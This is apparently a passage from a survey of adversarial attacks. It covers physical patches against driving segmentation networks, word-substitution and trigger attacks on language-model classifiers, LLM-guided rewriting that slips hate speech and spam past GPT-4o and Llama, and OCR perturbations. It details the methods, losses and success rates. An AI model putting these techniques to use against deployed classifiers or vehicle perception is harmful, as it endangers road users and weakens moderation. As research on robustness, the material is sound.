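| ICNet, scene 1 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| ICNet, scene 2 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| ICNet, scene 3 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| BiSeNet, scene 1 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| BiSeNet, scene 2 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| BiSeNet, scene 3 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| DDRNet, scene 1 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
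| DDRNet, scene 2 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| DDRNet, scene 3 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.59 |

Patches optimised for one position, the strongest kind on Cityscapes, had almost no effect here, never lowering the mIoU more than 0.02 below its value with the random patch. The scene-specific patches lowered it below that value by 0.06 on average and by 0.13 in the two best cases. Nesti and colleagues write that the scene-specific attack outperformed EOT in almost every combination, but on the rounded mIoU figures it was better in four of the nine, equal in four and slightly worse in one.

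The billboard's size in the image explains part of the gap between CARLA and Cityscapes. With CARLA's default field of view, the patch measures 150 by 300 pixels, or 2% of the image, from about 26 metres away. On Cityscapes, EOT patches of that size lowered the same three networks' mIoU by an average of 0.13 more than random patches did. The billboards in CARLA had less than half that effect, even though the attacker knew exactly where they stood.

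For the printed test, the team took 1,000 pictures of their own city with a dashboard camera and used EOT to optimise a patch for ICNet. They printed the patch as a poster 1 metre high and 2 metres wide and placed it outdoors. The poster changed ICNet's labels over a significant area of the picture, whereas a poster of random colours did not. But the errors stayed close to the poster, and the effect shrank with distance.

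Nobody had labelled the street pictures by hand, so the team could not calculate an mIoU. Rossolini and colleagues later estimated the effect by covering the poster in each frame with white pixels, running the network again and measuring the share of pixels outside the poster whose labels changed. That share stayed below 15% in most of the early frames they examined and was larger when the car was closer to the poster.

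Nesti and colleagues concluded that segmentation models, unlike classifiers and detectors, are fairly robust to real-world patches, and they questioned the practical relevance of such attacks. The survey *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022) repeats the contrast. But Nesti and colleagues compared their own mIoU scores with success rates that other teams had measured with different patches, distances and definitions of success. They did not run a classifier or a detector under the same conditions.

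### Two patches, and errors of the attacker's choice

Streets often have several billboards, so Rossolini and colleagues tried two patches at once. On Cityscapes, they compared one patch of 300 by 600 pixels with two of 212 by 424, which have the same total area. They scored only the pixels outside the patches:

| Model | One random patch | One optimised patch | Two random patches | Two optimised patches |
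|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICNet | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| BiSeNet | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| DDRNet | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.35 |

Splitting the patch made the attack considerably more effective against ICNet and DDRNet, as would be expected if each patch mainly affects the area around it. Against BiSeNet, however, a single patch worked better than two at smaller sizes, so the size of each patch may matter more for that network.

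In CARLA, Rossolini and colleagues added a second billboard of the same size. They report that this greatly improved the attack, but the average drop in mIoU relative to random patches on the same billboards grew only from 0.06 to 0.07. The largest increase was for ICNet in the third scene, from 0.04 to 0.10.

A driver is in more danger if a pedestrian vanishes from the segmentation than if some sky turns into building. Rossolini and colleagues therefore also tried to change one class and leave the rest alone, using two patches on Cityscapes. They first designed separate patches for each picture, then looked for patches that would work on every picture. The table gives the IoU of the attacked class before and after the attack:

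| Attack | Model | Patches for one picture | Same patches for all pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road to sidewalk | ICNet | 0.96 to 0.81 | 0.98 to 0.94 |
| Road to sidewalk | BiSeNet | 0.96 to 0.07 | 0.98 to 0.37 |
| Road to sidewalk | DDRNet | 0.97 to 0.00 | 0.98 to 0.12 |
| Pedestrians removed | ICNet | 0.48 to 0.19 | 0.76 to 0.73 |
| Pedestrians removed | BiSeNet | 0.56 to 0.30 | 0.85 to 0.70 |
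| Pedestrians removed | DDRNet | 0.65 to 0.26 | 0.89 to 0.88 |

A printed patch has to work as the car moves and the scene changes, so the last column is more relevant. Turning road into sidewalk worked well on DDRNet and partly on BiSeNet. Removing pedestrians hardly worked on any network, although Metzen and colleagues had managed it in 2017 with noise over the whole picture. Such noise covers pedestrians wherever they appear in each picture, whereas a patch can affect them only through context.

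### Patches on the object itself

An attacker can avoid much of this difficulty by putting the patch on the object they want the model to mislabel. Kontár and Horváth did this with a small segmentation network trained on computer-generated scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders. Across 100 test scenes, patches made for individual pictures changed 95% of the output pixels as intended. In some tests they drew the false outline by hand and the network reproduced it fairly closely, so the patches could change an object's predicted shape as well as its class.

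For a physical test, Kontár and Horváth optimised a patch to make the network label a cylinder as a cube. They varied the simulated viewing angle, distance and light, and moved the patch slightly. They also averaged each pixel with its neighbours before running the network, so that the attack could not depend on single pixels. They then stuck the printed patch on a real blue cylinder, which the network labelled as a cube in the example they show.

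This experiment showed that a printed patch can make a segmentation network mislabel an object. It provides little evidence about driving, because the network was small and recognized only three shapes, and the paper gives no success rate for the printed patch. Kontár and Horváth call for a more thorough study with more samples.

A manhole cover is a more practical place for a patch, because drivers expect to see manhole covers in the road and their designs vary. In *Adversarial Manhole*, Suryanto, Adiputra and colleagues (2024) designed a cover pattern to make DDRNet label that part of the road as an obstacle, such as a wall, vehicle or person. The pattern also targeted MonoDepth2, a model that estimates distance from a single image, to make the cover seem very close to the car.

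To place the pattern correctly, the computer finds the point on the road that each camera pixel shows. Its sideways position is

X = d·(u − c)/f

where d is the distance to the point and u, c and f have the same meanings as for the billboard. If f is 500, a pixel 200 to the right of the centre with a depth of 2.5 metres shows a point 1 metre to the right. The computer gives the pixel the colour that the cover has at that point.

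For segmentation, Suryanto and colleagues minimised two terms over the pixels on the cover:

−log(1 − P<sub>road</sub>) − log(max<sub>c</sub> P<sub>c</sub>)

P<sub>road</sub> is the probability of "road" at a pixel, and c runs over the obstacle classes. The first term falls as the probability of "road" falls, and the second falls as the highest obstacle-class probability rises. Other terms attacked the distance estimate, smoothed the pattern and kept it similar to pictures of real covers.

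They trained and tested the cover on pictures from CARLA. For comparison, they also ran Nesti and colleagues' public code under their own settings:

| Pattern on the road | Covered pixels no longer labelled road | Total area of wrong labels, relative to the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary manhole cover | 0% | 0 |
| Nesti and colleagues' method | 40% | 0.95 |
| Cover optimised against segmentation only | 96% | 1.08 |
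| Cover optimised against segmentation and distance | 96% | 1.02 |

The 96% figure includes only pixels on the cover. The total area of wrong labels is about the size of the cover, so the attack barely affected the road around it. Nesti and colleagues' method did much worse in the first column, but well over half of its errors fell outside the pattern. These results roughly match what each method was optimized for, since Nesti and colleagues excluded the pixels on the patch from their loss.

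An obstacle the size of a manhole cover could still be enough to make a car brake or swerve, so the attacker may not need to alter anything else. Distance is a bigger problem for the attacker, because in training the cover lay only 1.8 to 2.6 metres from the camera. A car at 30 km/h travels 2.6 metres in about 0.3 seconds, so it would reach the cover before it could react. Suryanto and colleagues tested other positions and found that the segmentation attack kept working except at the edges, but the attack on distance estimation weakened as the cover moved away.

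### Transfer between segmentation models

Nesti and colleagues made most of their patches with full access to the target network. They also tested each patch on the other networks and report that every patch lost some of its effect, though the amount varied. On Cityscapes with patches of 200 by 400 pixels, DDRNet scored 0.71 with a random patch and 0.59 with the patch made for it. Patches made for ICNet and BiSeNet each lowered its score to 0.62, about three-quarters of the drop caused by its own patch. PSPNet scored 0.23 with its own patch, but at least 0.67 with any of the others.

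In *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (Shekhar, Devkota and colleagues, 2025), transfer disappeared almost entirely. Shekhar and colleagues made one patch for each of seven networks and tested all seven patches on every network. Their loss was a simplified version of the 2022 one that averaged the cross-entropy over only the pixels that were still correct. The patches measured 200 by 200 pixels, or 1.9% of a Cityscapes picture. The table gives the mIoU:

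| Model | Random patch | Its own patch | Most effective patch made for another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIDNet-L | 0.900 | 0.791 | 0.898 |
| PIDNet-M | 0.862 | 0.732 | 0.861 |
| PIDNet-S | 0.865 | 0.779 | 0.863 |
| ICNet | 0.656 | 0.620 | 0.654 |
| BiSeNetV1 | 0.711 | 0.651 | 0.712 |
| BiSeNetV2 | 0.684 | 0.299 | 0.684 |
| SegFormer | 0.812 | 0.449 | 0.810 |

Even the large, medium and small versions of PIDNet did not share a weakness. An attacker would therefore need to know exactly which network a car uses, or optimise one patch against many networks at once. Shekhar and colleagues plan to try the second approach.

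SegFormer is a transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of a picture directly, while the other six are convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbourhoods step by step. In Shekhar and colleagues' examples, the convolutional networks made most of their errors near the patch. SegFormer's errors spread much further, and it labelled sky and trees at the far left and top of the picture as "building".

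These results come from image files. During training, Shekhar and colleagues resized and flipped the street scenes, then pasted the patch on at a fixed size in the centre. They argue that the attack should work however the scene looks. On a road, though, the camera would also see the patch itself from different distances and in different light, and the training did not account for those changes.

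Shrestha and colleagues' roof decal, however, transferred well to an unrelated network in simulation. The decal sat on the vehicle it was meant to hide, while Shekhar and colleagues' patches had to change the labels of other things. Hiding the object under a patch may depend less on how a particular network uses context, but nobody appears to have compared the two kinds of patch directly.

### Robust networks or too few posters?

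Nesti and colleagues' papers support two explanations for the weak printed results. In the main paper, they attribute the results to the networks' robustness. In the supplementary material, they describe the street test as preliminary, note that they kept the poster smaller than a legal billboard to save money, and say that such attacks could be a real threat.

The evidence for robustness comes mainly from the simulator. The patch there was 14 times the area of the printed poster, did not need printing and was tailored to its exact location, yet it had little effect in most scenes. Nesti and colleagues had also designed their loss for segmentation, whereas the RP2 stickers that Lu and colleagues tried on detectors in 2017 were made for another task. Attempts to remove pedestrians failed even in image files, where printing and weather have no effect.

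However, very few people have tried physical attacks on semantic segmentation. The street test used one optimised poster, one network and one place. The team chose ICNet, which they considered the most robust of their networks on Cityscapes, because it handled their street pictures well. With CARLA's default camera, a poster 2 metres wide would have to be less than 7 metres away to look as large as the simulated billboard does from 26 metres. The team never printed a scene-specific patch because they lacked the measurements for it.

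The digital results also suggest that segmentation models are not robust in general. A patch that could move around the image reduced PSPNet's mIoU to 0.01, and one covering 1.9% of the image nearly halved SegFormer's. A patch of the same size more than halved the mIoU of BiSeNetV2, a fast convolutional network. The evidence for robustness is strongest for a few fast networks, mainly ICNet and DDRNet, and for objects some distance from the patch. Even this evidence consists only of failed attacks, and proving robustness requires a different method, such as the certified defence in *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (2022).

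A more decisive experiment than the street test would test a full-sized billboard on a network that uses a lot of context, with hand-labelled pictures and a random billboard for comparison. PSPNet would be an obvious choice, but Nesti and colleagues left it out of the simulator and street tests because it is too slow for driving.

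## Attacks on language models by changing words, 2017 to 2026

Text consists of discrete tokens, so an attacker can't change a word slightly, as they can a pixel. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and an attacker can compute a gradient for those numbers. But a small step along the gradient usually ends at a point that doesn't correspond to any token. Formento, Foo and Ng (2025) note in *Confidence Elicitation* that moving from that point to a real token tends to produce unnatural text that loses the original meaning.

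Readers are another obstacle because they can see every changed word, and one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. If an attacker replaces "good" with "bad" in a film review and a classifier's answer changes from positive to negative, the new answer is correct.

Attackers therefore replace the pixel limit ε with rules about the text. They look for an altered text x′ such that

f(x′) ≠ y, and C<sub>1</sub>(x, x′), …, C<sub>n</sub>(x, x′) all hold

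where x is the original text, y the correct answer, f the model and each C a rule. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, group the rules into four kinds and illustrate them with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's" to "winter's" breaks the rule on meaning, and changing "compare" to "compares" breaks the rule on grammar. A third rule limits the number of edits. The fourth requires that readers suspect nothing, which they would if the line began "Am I gonna".

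Not every attacker needs all four. Someone trying to get a copied essay past a plagiarism checker needs correct grammar, but people who download a pirated PDF may not mind obvious alterations.

### Distracting sentences

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, attacked models that answer questions about a Wikipedia paragraph by picking out a few words from it. They added a sentence to the end of the paragraph without changing the original text. F1, the score used for the test set, SQuAD, measures how much the words of each answer overlap with those of the correct answer.

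The attack first alters the question to change its meaning. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution. The attack then picks a fake answer of the right type, such as "Central Park", and combines this with the altered question to form the statement "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowd workers correct the grammar and reject any sentence that contradicts the true answer. Finally, the attack tries up to five versions on the model and keeps the most damaging one.

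Across 16 models, the average F1 score fell from 75.4 to 36.4. The human score also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5, but mostly because people sometimes make mistakes and the attack kept the worst of several results. A version that added one approved sentence, chosen at random, gives a fairer comparison. It lowered the human score by 3.4 points and the models' average by about 29.

Jia and Liang contrast this weakness with the one that image attacks exploit, where a classifier reacts to a change that makes no difference to people. The models they tested failed to react to differences that people notice at once, such as NBC in place of ABC. In 96.6% of the failures they analysed, the model took its answer from the added sentence.

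Jia and Liang also tried adding ten arbitrary words, without regard to grammar. This cut the average F1 of four models to 6.7, but finding the words required the model's probabilities and many more queries, and the results transferred less well to other models. Training a model on the distracting sentences raised its F1 under attack from 34.8 to 70.4. The score fell back to 39.2 when Jia and Liang moved the sentence to the start of the paragraph and used different fake answers, apparently because the model had learned to ignore the last sentence.

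### Choosing a substitution with the gradient

An attacker who wants to change the text itself could try every possible substitution and measure the loss each time. For a text of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70, that means about 14,000 runs of the model for a single change. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, estimated the effect of every substitution from one run and one gradient calculation. Written with embeddings, their rule is to choose the replacement b for the current token a that gives the largest value of

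(e<sub>b</sub> − e<sub>a</sub>)·∇L

where e<sub>a</sub> and e<sub>b</sub> are the two embeddings and ∇L is the gradient of the loss at e<sub>a</sub>. Suppose that embeddings have two numbers and the gradient is (2, −1). A substitution that moves the embedding by (0.5, 0.1) scores 0.5 × 2 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.9. One that moves it by (0.2, −0.8) scores 0.2 × 2 + (−0.8) × (−1) = 1.2, so HotFlip chooses the second. Both moves end at real tokens, so the attack never has to convert a meaningless point back into text.

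The score is only an estimate, because it assumes the loss keeps rising at the same rate all the way to the new token. HotFlip therefore keeps several promising versions of the text and recalculates the gradient after each change.

HotFlip's main target was a news classifier that read text one character at a time. By changing at most 10% of an article's characters, HotFlip fooled the classifier on 98% of the articles it had classified correctly. HotFlip changed 4.2% of characters on average to make the classifier choose a wrong topic with at least 50% confidence. Human readers were barely affected, with a median accuracy of 87.5% on clean articles and 85.7% on altered ones. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that one wrong letter could make the classifier represent a word as a different word.

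Fooling a classifier by replacing whole words was much harder. Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a classifier of film reviews, replacing words only with others that had a similar embedding and the same part of speech. One or two replacements per review fooled the classifier on 41 reviews, 2% of those it had labelled correctly. In one of them, replacing "good" with the more positive "terrific" changed the classifier's label for a negative review.

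### Triggers that work on any text

HotFlip designs its changes for one text at a time. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for a short phrase t that causes the same error wherever somebody adds it. It is the phrase that

minimises E<sub>x</sub>[L(f(t; x), y′)]

where t; x is the phrase followed by the text x, and y′ is the output the attacker wants. The average over many texts plays the same role as the average over many scenes in Brown and colleagues' adversarial patch. The search starts with a filler such as "the the the" and replaces one token at a time by HotFlip's rule, with the sign reversed because the loss now has to fall.

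Adding three meaningless words to the start of positive film reviews cut a classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. On SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, added phrases of about ten tokens, called triggers, made a model give the attacker's chosen answer to 32% of "why" questions and 44% to 48% of "who", "when" and "where" questions. A six-token trigger made the smallest version of GPT-2, a text generator from 2019, produce explicitly racist text in 63 of 100 samples. The same trigger worked almost as often on a version three times the size.

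In the SNLI test, a model decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. When the second sentence did follow, adding the single word "nobody" to it cut accuracy from about 90% to below 1%, even on a model that Wallace and colleagues had not used to find the word. Theattack worked because "nobody" is strongly associated with contradictions in the training data. Models trained on SNLI learned this association as a shortcut, so a trigger word found using one model could work on another even if their designs had little in common.

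Such a trigger may therefore fail on a model trained on other data, which Wallace and colleagues left to later work. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) describes earlier triggers as so irregular that simple checks can detect them. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) reports triggers that work and look natural to people, but leaves finding the best balance between the two to future research.

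### Replacing words with synonyms

HotFlip and the trigger search need the model's gradient. TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced, needs only the scores that the model returns. It begins by ranking the words in the text by importance:

I(w) = F<sub>y</sub>(x) − F<sub>y</sub>(x without w)

F<sub>y</sub> is the model's score for the correct label. If a model gives a review a score of 0.95 for "negative", and 0.60 after the attack deletes "contrived", that word's importance is 0.35. If the deletion changes the label, the attack also adds the rise in the new label's score to the word's importance.

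TextFooler then takes the most important word and finds up to 50 near-synonyms, using embeddings designed to place synonyms close together. It keeps those with the same part of speech and uses a separate network to reject any that change the sentence's meaning too much. If one of the remaining words changes the model's answer, the attack ends. Otherwise, TextFooler substitutes the word that most lowers the correct label's score and moves to the next word in the ranking.

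The strongest target was BERT, then one of the best language models for classifying text. TextFooler cut its accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6% on IMDB film reviews, from 97.0% to 6.6% on Yelp reviews and from 89.4% to 4.0% on SNLI. It changed 6% of the words in the IMDB reviews, which are long, and 14% to 19% in the other two sets. The attack was much weaker without its ranking of words. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words at random in a set of one-sentence film reviews, BERT's accuracy was 68.3% instead of 11.5%.

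The attack needed an average of 1,134 queries to the target model for each IMDB review. Reviews altered to fool one of three models transferred poorly to the other two, which still labelled 75% to 90% of them correctly.

### Did the edits keep the meaning?

Jin and colleagues asked people to check 100 altered film reviews and 100 altered texts from SNLI. The judges gave the altered and original texts the same label for 92% of the film reviews and 85% of the SNLI texts, and mostly rated the meanings as similar.

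Morris and colleagues thought that asking people whether two sentences were similar was too lenient, since sentences that differ by a few words can seem similar and still mean different things. They instead asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28, close to "not sure", and an older synonym attack from *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018) averaged 2.70. In one case TextFooler had changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and BERT's new label of "negative" was reasonable because the meaning had changed.

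A grammar checker found more errors after the attack than before in 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the older attack's. Judges who saw a mixture of real and altered film reviews could tell which were which 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) collected human ratings of several attacks and similarly found that the language was often unnatural and that the original label often no longer applied.

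Morris and colleagues then ran TextFooler again with a grammar checker and much stricter limits on similarity, which they had set by asking people which changes preserved the meaning. The table gives the results on BERT:

| Texts | Meaning preserved (1 to 5), original limits | Meaning preserved, stricter limits | Attack success, original limits | Attack success, stricter limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
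| IMDB reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| One-sentence film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | n/a | n/a | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MultiNLI | n/a | n/a | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The rules on meaning caused almost all of the fall in the attack success rate. Removing the grammar checker raised the rate by less than two percentage points, while removing the limit on how far a replacement word could differ in meaning from the original raised it to between 53% and 87%.

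The stricter figures probably understate the weakness, because an automatic similarity score also rejects some good synonyms. Some of BERT's failures were genuine. For example, changing "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" made it label the review positive. But the original success rates of 85% to 95% overstated how often a change of wording alone could cause an error.

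The looser rules had also distorted comparisons between attacks. TextFooler's reported success rates were higher than those of the 2018 attack, but when Morris and colleagues gave both the same limits, the 2018 attack's search method did slightly better, though it needed more than 40 times as many queries.

### Large language models

BERT and GPT-2 are far smaller and older than the language models people now use, and few comparable measurements exist for newer ones. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025), TextFooler succeeded against GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, on 78.8% of the texts in one dataset, while A2T, another word-substitution attack, succeeded on 36.2%. *How Perturbations Propagate* (September 2026) tests character, word and synonym changes only on GPT-2 and on Qwen2.5 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters.

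Commercial models often return only an answer, without the scores that TextFooler needs. Formento and colleagues instead asked the model how confident it was. They prompted it for several guesses, each rated from "lowest" to "highest" confidence, and combined the ratings into an approximate probability for each label. Their attack then swaps up to five words for synonyms, keeping each swap that lowers the model's stated confidence in the right answer. On Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, they report higher success rates with fewer queries than the best earlier attack that used only the model's answers.

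Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, tested two larger models, GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, on spam, abuse and false statements. They compared an older attack, PromptAttack, with their own. PromptAttack has a language model add typos, swap synonyms or paraphrase the text without knowing why the target gave its answer. In the new attack, one model explains the target's answer, a second turns the explanation into instructions, a third rewrites the text and a fourth checks that the meaning is similar. The process repeats for up to eight rounds. These are the success rates:

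| Task | GPT-4o, unguided edits | GPT-4o, guided rewriting | Llama-3-70B, unguided edits | Llama-3-70B, guided rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-message spam | 1.0% | 51.5% | 0% | 63.5% |
| Hate speech | 0% | 96.8% | 1.1% | 98.9% |
| Toxic comments | 0% | 75.0% | 0% | 86.0% |
| False statements | 1.2% | 65.5% | 0% | 100% |
| Other spam | 0% | 47.4% | 0% | 61.3% |

Random typos and synonyms evidently do little damage now. But PromptAttack does not rank words by their effect on the target model, and this ranking accounted for most of the damage TextFooler did. PromptAttack's near-zero success rates therefore don't show that GPT-4o would resist a proper search for the best synonyms.

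Morris and colleagues' objection also applies to the high success rates for guided rewriting, because the rewriting can change whole sentences, and a hateful message that has become milder may no longer count as hateful. Sultana and colleagues found a similar problem in a simpler version of their attack. Many of its rewritten spam messages contained only fragments of the original, yet Llama still rated them as highly similar. Sultana and colleagues recommend GPT-4o for the similarity check. When they used GPT-4o to attack Llama-3-70B, success rates ranged from 48% to 93%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and none of these experiments covers the leading models of 2026.

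### Which changes survive on paper or in speech

All these researchers gave the altered text to the models as digital files. If the text reached the model through a scanner or a microphone instead, only some of the changes would survive.

Words that are printed or read aloud stay the same as long as the software recognises them correctly. An attacker could therefore print or speak a synonym, a distracting sentence or a trigger made of ordinary words. This gives word changes an advantage over printed patches, because the attacker can do all the searching on digital text and print only the final version.

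Misspellings survive on paper unless the recognition software corrects them, but most would be lost in speech because speech recognition normally produces standard spelling. Capital letters and punctuation also survive printing but have no sound of their own. HotFlip's character changes are therefore of little use in speech. A trigger can still work without its punctuation. Wallace and colleagues found that removing tokens such as punctuation from their "why" trigger raised its success rate on a different model from 50% to 73%, although removing any token weakened the triggers on the model they were made for.

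Invisible characters, such as zero-width spaces, can alter the tokens in a digital file without changing what a reader sees. They disappear when the text is printed or read aloud, so a scanner or microphone cannot pick them up. A lookalike letter from another alphabet does appear in print, but text-recognition software would probably read it as the ordinary letter.

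## Printed pages and played sound, 2018 to 2026

A language system may get its text from optical character recognition (OCR), which turns the ink on a page into letters, or from a speech recogniser, which transcribes a voice. An attacker can alter a few strokes of ink or add a faint sound so that this software passes on the wrong words, while people still read or hear the original.

Altered text and altered sound can both fool models as digital files. Several teams have also fooled a recogniser by playing altered sound through loudspeakers, but very few have tried to get altered text through a printer and a scanner.

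### One loss for ink and sound

Older OCR software cut a line of text into separate letters and classified each one. Newer systems read the whole line with one network, which gives a probability for every letter at each position along the line. Many speech recognisers do the same with short slices of sound. The software then merges neighbouring repeats and removes a "blank" symbol, so c-a-a-blank-t-t becomes "cat".

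Many sequences reduce to the same text. The usual loss, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), adds up the probabilities of all of them:

L(f(x), t) = −log Σ<sub>a∈A(t)</sub> ∏<sub>i</sub> p<sub>i</sub>(a<sub>i</sub>)

Here, t is the text, A(t) is the set of sequences that reduce to it, and p<sub>i</sub>(a<sub>i</sub>) is the probability that the network assigns to symbol a<sub>i</sub> at position i. For example, an output might have two positions, each with a probability of 0.6 for "a" and 0.4 for blank. The sequences a-a, a-blank and blank-a all reduce to "a", with probabilities of 0.36, 0.24 and 0.24, so the text "a" has a probability of 0.84 and a loss of 0.17.

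The attacker chooses a false text t and looks for the perturbation δ that

minimises c·L(f(x + δ), t) + ‖δ‖²

where the number c sets the balance between fooling the software and keeping the change small. The attack succeeds only if the whole output matches t, which is harder than changing a single label.

### Turning a word into its opposite

In *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images*, Song and Shmatikov (2018) used this objective against Tesseract, a popular open-source OCR program whose network they could inspect. They collected 120 pairs of opposites that look alike, such as "ascend" and "descend", and rendered the words as images in 16 fonts. After they made faint changes to the images, Tesseract reported the opposite word in 79% to 97% of cases, depending on the font.

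They then altered whole documents, using emails from Hillary Clinton's published correspondence. One email welcomed a decision to "increase" US forces in Afghanistan, and Tesseract read the word as "decrease". In another, it read the date of a dinner as Thursday, May 21 instead of Tuesday, May 19. Such changes are often possible, since 2,207 of the 7,945 emails contained at least one word from the list of opposites.

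Each perturbation works only in the line the attacker computed it for, because the network uses neighbouring letters to recognise each letter. A change that turns "in" into "ex" in "include" may fail in "internally". An attacker therefore can't reuse one altered word in many documents.

### How the error spreads to other programs

Song and Shmatikov also fed Tesseract's output to text classifiers. They chose the false words by trying replacements that differed from the original by at most two letters and keeping those that most changed the classifier's score. In one film review, "fun" became "junk".

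The image test used 250 reviews from each of two collections, all chosen because the word changes had already fooled the classifiers in plain text. The classifiers had judged all the original reviews correctly. After Tesseract read the altered images, the classifiers were right on only 5% of the one-sentence reviews and none of the longer IMDB reviews. The longer reviews needed fewer changes, and altering 1% to 2% of the words was enough to make the classifier very confident in the wrong answer. In a similar test with messages on four topics, the classifier assigned 86% of the texts to the topic the attacker had chosen.

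This attack avoids the objection that Morris and colleagues raised against synonym attacks. A person looking at the page still sees the original words, so the attacker doesn't have to preserve their meaning in the output. The output doesn't even have to be good English if only another program will read it.

Song and Shmatikov mention machine translation as another use of OCR but did not test it. A translator that received "decrease" in place of "increase" would presumably carry the error into its translation.

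### Hiding the change in a watermark

Faint noise is easier to see on white paper than in a photograph. In *Attacking Optical Character Recognition (OCR) Systems with Adversarial Watermarks*, Chen and Xu (2020) therefore confined the perturbation to the shape of a watermark, which readers are used to ignoring. Another version changed only the edges of the letters, so the result looked like a printing defect.

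They attacked a Chinese OCR network that recognised 5,989 characters. In each of 158 sentences, they tried to change one character to another that looked similar but reversed or altered the meaning. The table gives the share of images in which the software reported the chosen character:

| Where the attack could change the image | Original file | After strong JPEG compression | Tesseract, not used in the design |
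|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere | 92.4% | 38.6% | 19.6% |
| Inside a watermark shape | 60.8% | 46.2% | 19.0% |
| Inside a watermark already drawn in grey | 55.1% | 22.8% | 0% |
| Edges of the letters | 87.3% | 56.3% | 19.6% |

Restricting the attack to the letter edges reduced its success only slightly on the original files and gave the best result after compression. Other disturbances made the attack fail almost every time. Random black and white specks on 2% of the pixels cut the success rate of every version to below 5%, although the software then misread almost every image in some other way.

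An attacker who will accept any misreading may not need an optimised pattern. An ordinary watermark made the Chinese network misread 37.9% of the sentences and Tesseract misread 17.1%. With the optimised watermark shape, Tesseract misread 88%, but rarely as the attacker intended.

Chen, Sun and Xu (2020), in *FAWA*, extended the method to English and chose the watermark's position automatically. Their attack had a 100% success rate against Calamari-OCR, an open-source program, for both single letters and whole words. Letters stood out less against the grey background, so the attack needed only about 40% as much change as on white paper. When they moved the watermark about ten pixels away from the target letter, the success rate fell to between 36% and 45% in four of the five fonts.

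They also reversed the method, using the correct text as the target to design watermarks that helped the software. In the Courier font, an ordinary watermark reduced accuracy to 7%, and the helpful version restored it to 100%.

### What a printer does to altered text

Both watermark attacks used only rendered images. Most of Song and Shmatikov's tests were also digital, but they tested a printed attack too. They optimised the image at several sizes, as in EOT, and lowered the loss further than usual so that Tesseract would output the false word with high confidence. They printed the result on A4 paper and scanned it at 72 dots per inch. In the example they show, Tesseract read "superiority" as "inferiority".

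They report that some printed examples succeeded but give no success rate, and they describe printing as a serious obstacle. The change to the word "superiority" was about five times as large as in their digital examples, and the word looked noisy. Tesseract returns no text when an image seems too poor, and in a test on 500 images of words, it rejected more of them as the perturbation grew. The attacker has to make the change large enough for the scanner to record but small enough for Tesseract to accept, whereas a noisy sticker on a stop sign doesn't have to pass a check like Tesseract's.

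OCR programs also prepare images differently. OCRopus, for example, first turns every pixel fully black or white, which removes nearly all of a faint perturbation. Song and Shmatikov found that their adversarial images did not fool it.

The largest print-and-scan experiments have used ballot marks, which require only a yes-or-no decision. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) lists three sources of damage: slight misalignment in the scanner, shifts in brightness, and dithering, where the printer imitates grey with a pattern of dots. Dithering would probably weaken the watermark attacks, because they rely on many slightly different greys.

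In these experiments, as in those by Kamal and colleagues, digital results predicted printed results poorly. The networks VGG-16 and Twins were highly vulnerable to altered files but not especially vulnerable to printed marks, whereas CaiT was especially vulnerable to printed marks. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) describes a test of 32,000 printed marks, made with eight attacks that did not use the models' gradients. No test of this size appears to exist for printed words.

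Recent research has turned to systems that interpret whole documents. Nguyen Tien and Le (2025), in *Robustness Evaluation of OCR-based Visual Document Understanding under Multi-Modal Adversarial Attacks*, attacked models that combine the recognised words with boxes marking each word's position on the page. Altering whole lines, and changing the text, pixels and boxes together, did the most damage. An attacker who controls only the printed page can't edit the boxes directly, because the software creates them after scanning.

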